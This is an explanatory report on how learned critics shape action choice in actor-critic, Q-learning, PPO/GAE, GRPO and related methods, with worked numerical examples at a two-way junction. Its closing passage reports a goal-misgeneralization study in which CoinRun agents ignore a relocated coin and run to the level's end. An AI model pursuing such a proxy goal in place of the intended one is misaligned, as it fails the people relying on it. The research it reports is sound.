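# How critics enter action selection in actor-critic, Q-learning and search-based agents

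## Actors, critics and the choice of an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The program, or agent, interacts with an environment, such as a board game, a simulated world or a physical machine. At each step the agent is in some state (for example, the position on the board or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints). It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Nobody shows it the correct action, so it has to find out by trying which actions lead to more reward, even when the reward arrives much later.

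Many of these agents contain a critic, a learned estimate of future reward. Designers use critics in several ways, and the damage from a wrong estimate depends heavily on the use. In some agents the critic determines every action, while in others an engineer could delete it after training without changing the agent's behavior.

### Returns, policies and values

What an agent learns to maximise is the return, the total reward from a given moment on. Most agents discount later rewards, which means that they multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1.0 counts as 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. In symbols, the return at time t is

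G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … = r_t + γ G_{t+1}

The right-hand form makes critics practical because it splits the return into the reward the agent is about to see and a smaller copy of the same problem, starting one step later.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. If an agent stores and trains its policy as a component separate from any critic, that component is the actor. An agent can have a policy without an actor, because it can compute its choices from other numbers each time it acts.

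Three quantities describe the value of states and actions under a given policy. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows the policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Since V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, the advantages in any state average to zero under the same weights.

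For example, an agent at a junction can turn left and receive a reward of 1.0 one step later, or turn right and receive 0.6. The turn itself gives no reward, the episode ends when the agent receives the later reward, and γ is 1, so rewards are not discounted. The action values are therefore 1.0 for left and 0.6 for right. Under a policy that chooses each side with equal probability, the junction's value is 0.8, and the advantages are +0.2 for left and −0.2 for right. Under a policy that always turns left, the junction's value would be 1.0. The action values would stay the same, because the agent makes no choices after the turn.

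These are the true values, which an agent does not know at the start. A critic is the agent's estimate of them. It is badly wrong at first and often remains somewhat wrong. The word applies to estimates of both V and Q, as in Jaeger and Geiger's *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

### How a critic learns

The obvious way to train a critic is to let the agent finish an episode, add up the rewards that followed each state, and move the critic's estimate for that state towards the total. This works, but the totals vary a great deal from one episode to the next, and the critic cannot learn from an episode until it is over.

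Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using the split form of the return. If the estimates were right, the value of a state would equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The amount by which a single step misses this is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has left, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The critic updates its estimate by V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ, where η is a small learning rate. The estimate for s goes up when the error δ is positive, meaning the step went better than the critic predicted, and down when δ is negative.

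Bootstrapping uses the estimated value of a later state in place of rewards not yet observed, so it corrects one guess with another. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, likens this to the blind "being led by the slightly less blind", because the later guess includes one real reward and so tends to be more accurate.

In the junction example, suppose every estimate starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent turns left twice. On the first trip, the turn produces no error, because it brings no reward and leads to a place with an estimate of zero. The reward of 1.0 that follows produces an error of 1.0 and raises the estimate for the left-hand place to 0.5. On the second trip, the turn produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the estimate for the junction to 0.25 before the agent receives that trip's reward. The reward's effect on the estimates has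 reached back one step, and in a longer chain it would reach further back with each repetition. Barto traces the same backward movement in an animal that gets its food only at the end of a sequence of movements.

After many random trips, the estimate for the junction hovers around 0.8, and it settles there if the learning rate shrinks over time. Even with a perfectly accurate critic, a left turn still yields an error of 0 + 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2 and a right turn yields −0.2. These errors average to zero, and each equals the advantage of its turn. More generally, Lee (2026) derives in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that with an exact critic, the average TD error following a given action equals that action's advantage. Actor-critic methods therefore use the TD error both to correct the critic and to evaluate the action.

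### Where the actor and the critic come from

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, described a system of two simple neuron-like units that learned to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by applying forces to the cart's base. When the pole falls, the push that caused the fall may have come many steps earlier, and the failure alone does not identify it. One of the units, the Adaptive Critic Element, helped with this problem by learning to predict future reinforcement, so that every push could be graded immediately. Richard Sutton was developing its learning rule for his doctoral thesis, and Barto traces the idea back to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program.

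In Barto's later account, the actor has one unit for each possible action. The current state excites these units to different degrees, they compete, and the agent takes the action of the most active one. The TD error arrives a moment later. A positive error changes the winning unit's connections so that the unit responds more strongly to that state in future, a negative error changes them the other way, and a zero error leaves them unchanged. The other units' connections do not change on that step. The critic uses the same error to adjust its own weights by nearly the same rule.

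Modern versions keep the 1983 division of labour between actor and critic but replace the competing units with a neural network that outputs probabilities. *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, by Konda and Tsitsiklis, analyses a family of methods in which the critic learns from TD errors and the actor updates its parameters using an approximation of the policy gradient, which is the direction of change that raises expected return.

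### Acting time and training time

In Barto's account, the critic has no part in the competition between the actor's units. Its estimate goes into the TD error, which changes the actor's connections and so affects what the agent does when it next meets a similar state. This report therefore distinguishes acting time, when the agent chooses an action with its current parameters, from training time, when an algorithm updates those parameters.

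Large modern systems often keep the actor's choice of actions well separate from the critic's evaluation of them. In Lee's training loop for robots, the current actor first collects a batch of complete episodes, choosing every action without the critic. The algorithm then uses a frozen copy of the critic to grade those actions, adjusts the actor accordingly, fits the critic to new targets and discards the batch. After training, the robot can run on the actor without the critic.

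Other systems update after every step, so action selection and updating alternate quickly and are easy to confuse. Even then, a critic that works only through updates cannot affect the agent's current choice.

### Why Q can choose and V alone cannot

Whether a critic can choose actions at all depends partly on what it estimates. Take an agent at the junction with a perfect set of state values: 0.8 for the junction, 1.0 for one place beyond it and 0.6 for the other. If the agent has no information about which turn leads to which place, these numbers do not help it to choose. Murphy makes the general point that a state-value function does not by itself yield a policy. What is missing is a model, meaning something that gives the reward and the next state (or the probabilities of various next states) for each action. With a model, the agent can look one step ahead and take

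the action a that maximises R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward and E[V(s′)] the average value of the states that a may lead to. In a board game the rules supply most of this for free, since a program can list the position that each legal move produces. A robot or a trading program has no such list.

An agent whose critic estimates action values can choose an action without predicting where it leads, because training has already included the consequences in the estimates. If the estimates are 1.0 for turning left and 0.6 for turning right, the greedy choice is to turn left. However, the critic must learn an estimate for every action in every state. When actions are continuous, like the torques in a robot's joints, even finding the largest estimate is hard.

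A critic that estimates only V is enough to train an actor because the algorithm computes the TD error after the agent has acted and observed the next state, s′. Before the agent acts, it would need a model to predict s′.

### Five uses and one test

Critics influence an agent's choice of action in five main ways. A critic can provide a baseline, which the training algorithm subtracts from the observed return to reduce noise in its estimate of the policy gradient. In methods such as advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the critic's estimate replaces rewards that the agent has not yet collected when the algorithm grades an action. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), training adjusts the actor to increase the critic's score for its actions. In Q-learning, there is no separate actor, and the agent takes the action with the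 highest estimate. In a tree search, the critic scores the positions where the search stops looking ahead, and those scores feed into the choice of move.

Knowing what a critic estimates is not enough to tell which of these uses it has. In Murphy's summary of popular methods, Q-learning, DDPG and SAC all learn an action-value function, but only DDPG and SAC also learn a policy. Two agents could have the same value estimates and use them at different times. A better way to tell the uses apart is to change the critic's estimates and see which actions change. The change might affect the agent's next action, or only its later actions, after training has passed the change on to the actor. It might also affect neither on average, because the disturbances to individual updates cancel out over many of them.

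How a critic affects action selection bears on whether it resembles a desire or a prediction. Philosophers commonly think of desires as moving their owners to act, whereas a prediction can be wrong without moving anyone. A critic is at least a candidate for being described as a desire if its errors directly affect the agent's actions, and is more easily described as a prediction if they don't.

The test can be run at the junction with two edits, each of which introduces an error into the critic. Neither edit changes the actual rewards or the actor, if there is one. Continued training would tend to correct either error, because the critic would keep learning from the actual rewards, so the test concerns only what happens while the error lasts.

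Edit one raises the critic's estimate of the junction itself from 0.8 to 1.4, which is more than the reward on any route out of it. Edit two raises the critic's estimate of the place on the right, and so of turning right, from 0.6 to 1.2. In a critic that stores action values, this changes the entry for turning right at the junction. The true reward on the right is still 0.6, but the estimate is now higher than the 1.0 on the left. Both errors are 0.6, but edit one applies to the state the agent is in whichever way it turns, while edit two applies to only one of the turns.

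## The critic as a baseline

When a critic serves as a baseline, the training algorithm credits each action with the observed return minus the critic's estimate for the state. This subtraction provably leaves the average update unchanged, however wrong the critic is. The baseline reduces noise, which is the purpose textbooks give for it, but it also affects which policy the agent ends up with. Researchers took much longer to understand this second effect.

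### The policy gradient

Let θ be the actor's parameters and J(θ) the expected return from the start of an episode. The policy gradient, ∇J, is the vector of derivatives of J with respect to each parameter. It is hard to compute because changing θ changes both the agent's actions and the states it visits, and the agent usually has no formula for how the states will change.

The policy gradient theorem removes this difficulty. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods*, prove it for episodes without discounting, starting from the fact that a state's value is the average of its action values:

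V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The product rule gives

∇V(s) = Σ_a Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s) + Σ_a π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a)

Now Q(s,a) is the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state. The environment fixes the rewards and the transition probabilities, so θ affects Q(s,a) only through the next state's value, and ∇Q(s,a) is the average of ∇V(s′). The gradient at one state is thus a local term plus the average gradient at the next state, which expands in the same way. Expanding to the end of the episode leaves only local terms, one for each state visited:

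∇J = E[ Σ_t Σ_a Q(s_t,a) ∇π(a|s_t) ]

No derivative of the state probabilities remains. The inner sum still runs over all actions, though, and the agent takes only one per visit. Multiplying and dividing by π(a|s), and using the identity ∇π/π = ∇log π, turns the sum into an average over the actions the agent actually takes:

Σ_a Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) = E[ G ∇log π(a|s) ]

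The last step holds because the observed return G equals Q(s,a) on average. The resulting update, θ ← θ + ηG∇log π(a|s), is the core of the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The vector ∇log π(a|s) points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and the return determines how far the parameters move that way.

### Why the baseline cancels

If every return is positive, REINFORCE makes every action it samples more probable, and good actions win only because their pushes are larger. Subtracting a baseline b(s) lets below-average actions count against themselves. The update becomes θ ← θ + η(G − b(s))∇log π(a|s). Its average differs from the old one by the average of b(s)∇log π(a|s), which is

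Σ_a π(a|s) b(s) ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s)
= b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s)
= b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s)
= b(s) ∇1 = 0

In the first step the probabilities cancel, and b(s) moves outside the sum because it is the same for every action. The next step exchanges the sum and the gradient. The action probabilities in a state always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The policy can raise the probability of one action only by lowering others, so a number credited equally to all of them has no net effect.

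The proof works for any baseline b(s) that does not vary with the action, even one that is inaccurate or does not estimate anything. If b varied with the action, it would have to stay inside the sum. The proof also assumes that the agent drew the action from the same policy whose gradient the algorithm is estimating. It covers only the subtracted baseline, so G must be the full return the agent observed. If the algorithm replaces part of G with the critic's estimate for the next state, as A2C and PPO do, that estimate depends on the action that led there, and its errors no longer cancel.

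Sutton and Barto do not call REINFORCE with a learned baseline an actor-critic method. In lecture slides for a University of Alberta course, Marlos Machado summarizes their criterion by saying that a value function becomes a critic when the algorithm also applies it to the second state of each transition. By contrast, *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the name "actor-critic" for methods that add a trainable model of the state value. Under the wider definition of a critic as any learned estimate of return, a learned baseline is also a critic, though its role is very limited.

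### Edit one at the junction

The junction from the previous section shows how limited the critic's role is as a baseline. Suppose the actor stores one number, a logit, for each turn, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. If the logits are equal, the agent turns left half the time. The derivative of log π with respect to the left logit is then +0.5 after a left turn and −0.5 after a right turn, so a single trip gives a gradient estimate of 0.5(1.0 − b) or −0.5(0.6 − b), respectively.

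| Baseline b | Estimate after a left turn | Estimate after a right turn | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no baseline) | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 (true value) | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1.4 (edit one) | −0.2 | +0.4 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2.0 | −0.5 | +0.7 | 0.1 | 0.36 |

The mean is 0.1 in every row, as the proof requires. The variance is (0.8 − b)²/4, so overestimates and underestimates of the same size increase it equally. Edit one raises the variance from zero to 0.09, which is still less than the 0.16 of an agent with no baseline. By this measure, a critic that is wrong by 0.6 is better than none, though a baseline of 2.0 would be worse than none.

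Individual updates can still point the wrong way. A left turn earns the better reward, 1.0, but this is below the edited critic's estimate of 1.4, so the update lowers the probability of turning left. A right turn falls 0.8 short of the estimate, and its update raises the probability of turning left by twice as much. Over 100 trips under the same policy, about 50 left turns contribute −0.2 each and about 50 right turns contribute +0.4 each. The total is 10, an average of 0.1 per trip, which equals the true gradient.

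In the test, an error in the critic does not change the agent's next action, because the actor chooses it without using the critic. Later actions can change, but the error's average effect on the update to the current policy is zero.

### The baseline with the least variance

The true state value removed all the variance at the junction only because the policy was 50/50. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recount that researchers long chose baselines by intuition. Sutton suggested the average reward in 1984. Williams proved that a baseline adds no bias, but in 1992 he still saw no basis for preferring one to another. By then, Peter Dayan had derived the optimal baseline for two actions with immediate rewards, which weights each action's expected reward by the probability of the other action.

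If the agent turns left 90% of the time, the junction's value is 0.96, whereas Dayan's baseline is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64. With 0.64, both turns give a gradient estimate of 0.036 and the variance is zero. With the true value, 0.96, the estimates are 0.004 and 0.324. That is a quarter of the variance without a baseline, but not zero. So when Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe the state value as the variance-minimising choice, they are right only in special cases. The general formula, which Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) give in *Beyond variance reduction*, is

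b* = E[ G‖∇log π‖² ] / E[ ‖∇log π‖² ]

This is an average of the returns in which an action counts for more if it moves the parameters further, as rare actions do.

Weaver and Tao also proved that the best constant baseline for a whole task approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In a three-state test problem, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 and very close to the average at γ = 0.99. Most deep learning systems instead use a learned state value as the baseline. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls that choice a heuristic with little formal justification, though clearly a useful one.

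### What the expected gradient leaves out

The cancellation proof concerns the average update from one fixed policy. In training, each update changes the policy the agent uses to choose its next action, so the order of the updates matters as well as their average.

A low baseline makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, and a high one makes it more likely to try something else. A single large update at the junction shows this. Suppose the step size is 1 and the agent starts at 50/50. If it turns right, the probability of another right turn rises to 65% with no baseline and falls to 31% with edit one's baseline of 1.4. If it turns left, the probability of another left turn rises to 73% with no baseline and falls to 40% with edit one's. With a baseline of 0.8, the probability of left rises to 55% after either turn.

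Chung and colleagues call these committal and non-committal behaviour, and they designed an experiment in which variance could not explain the difference. Variance is quadratic in the baseline, with its minimum at b*, so the baselines b* + ½ and b* − ½ give the same variance. The task was a three-armed bandit, a one-state problem with three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent initially chose the arm worth 0 nearly 88% of the time. It learned by natural policy gradient. For a softmax policy, this method divides the update to the chosen action's logit by that action's probability, so rare actions cause large changes.

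They ran 15 trials with each baseline. With the low baseline, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the arm worth 0.7. With the high baseline, all 15 reached the best arm, though some did so slowly. The minimum-variance baseline itself also led some runs to the wrong arm, while the true state value did not. Chung and colleagues also proved that for this bandit the minimum-variance baseline can lead to permanent failure with positive probability, while a noisier baseline, set between the best and second-best rewards, succeeds with probability 1. A baseline in that gap raises the best arm's probability whichever arm the agent pulls. At the junction, any baseline between 0.6 and 1.0 has the same property.

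A baseline below every reward can lead the policy to converge on the wrong action. In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs converged on the zero-reward arm, with more failures at larger step sizes. The ordinary policy gradient is safer in this setting. Chung and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches the better arm, though they also found that it could stay near the wrong one for a long time.

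Their last experiment used a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. Lower baselines again made the policy deterministic sooner. With a baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance level, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines collected more reward but did not quite converge on the best route. The experiment used exact action values, so estimation error in a critic did not affect these results.

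The trouble arises because the agent learns only from the actions its current policy selects. Chung and colleagues proved that, in a bandit, the learned policy converges on the best action with any bounded baseline, even a badly wrong one, if a separate policy chooses the training actions and keeps trying all of them often enough, and the algorithm corrects for the difference between the two policies.

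*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2022) explains why the true state value works so well as a baseline. With natural policy gradient, an agent without a baseline can settle on an inferior action forever, whereas one that uses the true state value converges to the best policy with probability 1. Reduced variance cannot account for this difference, because the variance of the gradient estimate has no upper limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without the baseline.

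They found that the baseline slows the policy's changes as it settles on an action. When the policy has nearly settled on turning right at the junction, the state's value is close to 0.6, so the reward of 0.6 differs little from it and further right turns hardly change the policy. Without a baseline, each right turn counts as +0.6 and the probability of turning left shrinks exponentially, possibly fast enough that the agent never turns left again. With the baseline, that probability shrinks no faster than about 1/t after t updates, which is slow enough that the agent is certain to try left eventually, and a left turn then counts as almost +0.4. This can take a long time. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, Mei and colleagues started the policy at 88% on an action worth 0.95, when the best was worth 0.97. The policy took about eight million updates to escape.

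A critic stuck at 1.4 would instead push the agent off whichever turn it favoured. This would keep the agent from locking on to the right but also make it hard to settle on the left. An underestimate is more serious because it can end exploration altogether. These results come mostly from small problems with exact values, and Mei and colleagues leave estimated baselines as an open question. The results refute the claim that a baseline affects only variance, but they don't measure the size of the effect in a large neural network.

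### How accurate trained critics are

Critics' estimates in deep reinforcement learning are often far from the true values. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) examined agents trained on simulated robots with PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). The critics fitted their training targets well, even on held-out data. But on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, their estimates were off from the agent's actual returns by about 50%.

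To measure the effect of this inaccuracy, the team compared gradient estimates using a zero baseline, the agent's own critic, and a much better value function fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy. The better function reduced the variance considerably. The agent's own critic reduced it only slightly at the roughly 2,000 samples per update that implementations normally use, yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than those trained with the critic.

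The effects Chung and Mei's teams described may well contribute to that mismatch, but the experiment cannot show whether they do. These agents normally compute advantages by a method that also uses the critic's estimates of later states, so their critics were not used only as baselines. A better fit does seem to help. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, searched among slightly altered copies of the critic for one that predicted returns better, and their agents learned from fewer samples and reached higher returns on standard control tasks.

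### Baselines without a critic

The proof holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action, so the baseline need not come from a learned network. Developers of language models often use baselines computed without one. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward often arrives only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

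PPO needs a critic to provide the baseline, and *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on language models for managing mobile networks, says this critic is about as large as the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 140 GB, which a separate critic doubles. It also says that the value of a half-written answer is very hard to predict, and that wrong values lead to gradients in the wrong direction. If the critic is used only as a baseline, its errors can misdirect single updates but not their average. PPO also uses its critic for more than a baseline, so errors there can affect the average too.

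Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the critic. The model writes a group of K answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward is the baseline. The standard version divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1, and *CRAFT* described it in 2026 as the de facto choice for training reasoning.

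Strictly speaking, the group average breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, because the average the algorithm subtracts from each answer's reward includes that reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this by averaging only the other K − 1 answers' rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019). *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased because the model samples its answers independently, so the other answers' rewards do not depend on the answer the algorithm is grading.

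The violation is almost harmless. Suppose one of eight answers is correct. RLOO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1/7. Subtracting the full average gives 7/8 and −1/8, the same numbers multiplied by 7/8. *Le Critique* (2026) derives the general factor for K answers, (K − 1)/K, which a slightly larger step size would cancel. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports only a modest difference in practice.

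Dividing by the standard deviation is less harmless, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. It multiplies the advantages by about 3 when one answer in eight is correct and by 2 when four are, so prompts on which the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds get extra weight. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies both this division and division by answer length as sources of statistical bias.

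The group average cannot track how the value of the text changes as it develops. Mishra and colleagues show that every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. A good critic could give these tokens different advantages, even if it served only as a baseline. If the chance of success was 0.3 at the start and 0.9 after the decisive step, the tokens in a correct answer would get an advantage of about 0.7 up to and including that step, and about 0.1 after it. This would reduce the noise in the gradient without changing its average.

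A group also provides no training signal when all its rewards are equal, because every advantage is then zero. This happens on more prompts as the model improves. Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that the answers in a group changed the model's parameters along only about two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight answers. The model still learned faster with larger groups, because they gave better estimates of those directions.

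They also argue that in tasks with a reward at each of several turns, GRPO has a bias that grows from turn to turn, because it subtracts the value of the original prompt from the total reward, including rewards already received. This biases the advantage estimate but need not bias the gradient, because neither the prompt's value nor the past rewards depend on the current action, so both cancel on average, as any baseline does. The gradient does become noisier, which may be a serious problem in a long task.

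*Le Critique* proposes bringing value functions back to language-model training and giving them information that the policy does not have. The baseline stays unbiased if the extra information is statistically independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference solution written in advance meets that condition, but the model's own finished answer generally does not, because it contains that token.

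## The critic as a stand-in for later reward in A2C and PPO

A2C and PPO usually use the critic in two ways. They subtract its estimate for the current state as a baseline, and they use its estimates for states the agent reached after acting in place of the rewards that followed. Introductions to these algorithms often mention only the baseline. Errors in the baseline cancel out on average, but errors in the estimates for later states need not, and they can push the actor towards a worse action however much data it collects.

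Engineers accept this risk because replacing later reward with the critic's estimate reduces noise. A full return varies with chance events after an action, and a baseline cannot remove that variation because its value is fixed before the agent acts. Suppose the right-hand reward at the junction were 1.2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The full return after a right turn would be either 1.2 or 0, while an accurate critic's estimate for the place on the right would be 0.6 every time.

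### n-step returns in A2C

A2C runs the current policy for a short segment, often five steps, and then updates the actor and the critic. If the episode is still going, the algorithm adds up the rewards from the segment and appends the critic's estimate for the state where the segment stopped. For an action followed by n observed rewards, this gives the n-step return:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n})

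Subtracting V(s_t) from the estimated return gives an estimate of the advantage. In the usual version, the estimate for the first action of a five-step segment uses five observed rewards, and the estimate for the last action uses only one. Using fewer observed rewards reduces noise but increases bias, an error in the average that more data does not remove. The slides for Stanford's *Actor Critic Methods* lecture list the drawback as "higher bias if value is wrong (it always is)".

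Edit two raises the critic's estimate for the place on the right from 0.6 to 1.2. Its effect on the credit for a right turn depends on where the segment stops. If the segment runs on to the reward, the algorithm credits the turn with the true 0.6. If it stops just after the turn, the credit is the critic's 1.2. An agent that repeats the two-step trip in five-step segments makes one in five of its right turns at the end of a segment, so the average credit for a right turn is 0.72.

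### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually avoids choosing a single n. It uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed and named in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, though the formula itself is older. Let A(n) be the advantage estimate from the n-step return. A(1) is the TD error δ_t, and A(2) is the sum of two TD errors:

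A(2) = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²V(s_{t+2}) − V(s_t) = δ_t + γδ_{t+1}

The estimate V(s_{t+1}) drops out because the first error adds it and the second subtracts it. In the same way, A(n) is the discounted sum of the first n TD errors. GAE averages all of these estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, at each extra step:

Â_t = (1−λ)(A(1) + λA(2) + λ²A(3) + …)

The TD error that comes l steps after the action appears in every A(n) with n greater than l. Its total weight is therefore (1−λ)(λ^l + λ^{l+1} + …) = λ^l, and the average simplifies to

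Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, only the first TD error remains. At λ = 1, the critic's estimates for all later states cancel, leaving the full return minus V(s_t), so the critic is only a baseline. For any λ below 1, estimates for later states stay in the sum.

Schulman and colleagues also interpret the TD errors more intuitively, as rewards that the critic has moved earlier in time. Reaching a state with a high value estimate counts as an immediate gain. If the reward fails to arrive, a later TD error is negative and cancels the gain. λ sets how much of that correction reaches the original action.

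If e(s) is the critic's error in state s, the return that GAE credits to an action is, on average,

Q(s_t,a) + (1−λ)E[ γe(s_{t+1}) + λγ²e(s_{t+2}) + … ]

Any part of the second term that is the same for every action cancels, as a baseline does. The gradient is biased only if the critic's errors differ between the places that different actions lead to. If the critic overestimated both sides of the junction by 0.6, the average update there would still be correct at every λ.

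### Edit two in training

In edit two, the critic overestimates only the right turn. With γ = 1 and the critic held fixed, its estimates are 0.8 for the junction, 1.0 for the left and 1.2 for the right. A left turn produces a TD error of +0.2, then zero. A right turn produces 1.2 − 0.8 = +0.4, then 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 when the reward arrives. The advantage estimate for turning right is therefore 0.4 − 0.6λ. Adding the baseline of 0.8 gives a credited return of 0.6 + 0.6(1 − λ).

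When both turns are equally likely, the mean gradient for the left logit is a quarter of the difference between the two credited returns, or 0.1 − 0.15(1 − λ).

| λ | Return credited to left | Return credited to right | Mean gradient towards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.0925 |
| 1/3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.05 |

At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the edit weakens the push towards the left by 7.5%. Below λ = 1/3, it reverses the push whatever the current probabilities are, so the actor would drift towards always turning right and earning 0.6 instead of 1.0.

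Setting λ to 0.95 is safe here only because the reward comes so soon. If the right-hand road had k places on it, each with a true value of 0.6 and an estimate of 1.2, the credited return would be 1.2 − 0.6λ^k. At λ = 0.95, the gradient would point the wrong way once k reached 22.

Edit one raises the estimate for the junction itself. That estimate is only a baseline for the action taken there, so the average update at the junction still doesn't change at any λ. But if the agent had an earlier choice about whether to go to the junction, the inflated estimate would count as later reward for that choice and could bias its update.

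As before, neither edit changes the agent's next action. Edit two changes behaviour only through updates, which put the new preference in the actor's own parameters. The agent would therefore still favour the right if the critic were then deleted.

In ordinary training the critic would keep learning. Each right turn ends in a TD error of −0.6, which lowers the inflated estimate, so the harm depends on whether the critic corrects the estimate before the actor has changed much. An underestimate can last longer because it steers the actor away from the state where the critic would learn to correct it. PPO also clips its updates, so once an action's probability has changed by about 20% in the direction its advantage favours, that action stops contributing to the policy update until the next batch. Clipping slows the change that a critic's error causes in the actor but does not alter the direction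 of that change.

Schulman and colleagues tested values of λ on simulated control tasks. The best range was 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a two-legged walker with ten actuators. They found the bias at λ = 0 too large. They also updated the actor before refitting the critic to the same batch, because a critic that fitted the batch perfectly would make every TD error zero and leave the actor nothing to learn from.

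### Layers shared by the actor and the critic

A critic can also influence an actor if the two share part of a neural network. In many implementations, the same early layers feed both the action probabilities and the value estimate, so training the value estimate changes layers that the actor also uses. This complicates the editing test, because editing only the critic's final layer doesn't change the next action, but retraining the whole network to produce a different estimate could.

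In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of sharing a network between the actor and critic, using the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark. Sharing was critical for PPO in these games, apparently because learning to predict returns produces visual features that the actor needs. But the actor's and critic's objectives can interfere with each other, and sharing forces the actor and critic to train on the same data the same number of times.

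Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) keeps the actor and the critic in separate networks and gives the actor's network an extra value output. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, PPG trains the actor and the critic with PPO for 32 rounds, making one pass over each batch. In the second, it makes six passes over the data from all 32 rounds, training the extra output to predict returns while a penalty keeps the action probabilities close to their values at the start of the phase. Over 100 million steps, PPG was more sample-efficient than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game.

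PPO did best with three passes over each batch, whereas one pass was almost always enough for PPG's actor. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the extra passes in PPO help mainly by training the critic. Running PPG's second phase too often hurt performance. A single-network version that blocked the critic's gradient from the shared layers during the PPO rounds did almost as well as the two-network version. *DNA* (2022) uses a similar scheme, with a separate phase that transfers what the value network has learned to the policy network.

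PPG's extra output is an unusual critic because the algorithm never uses its return estimates to evaluate or choose actions. It affects behaviour only through the features it helps the network learn, and Cobbe and colleagues judged that in Procgen these features mattered more than having a more accurate critic.

### When the actor and the critic disagree

In unfamiliar situations, an actor can favour different things from the critic that helped to train it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found a case of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents with λ = 0.95 on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they later moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

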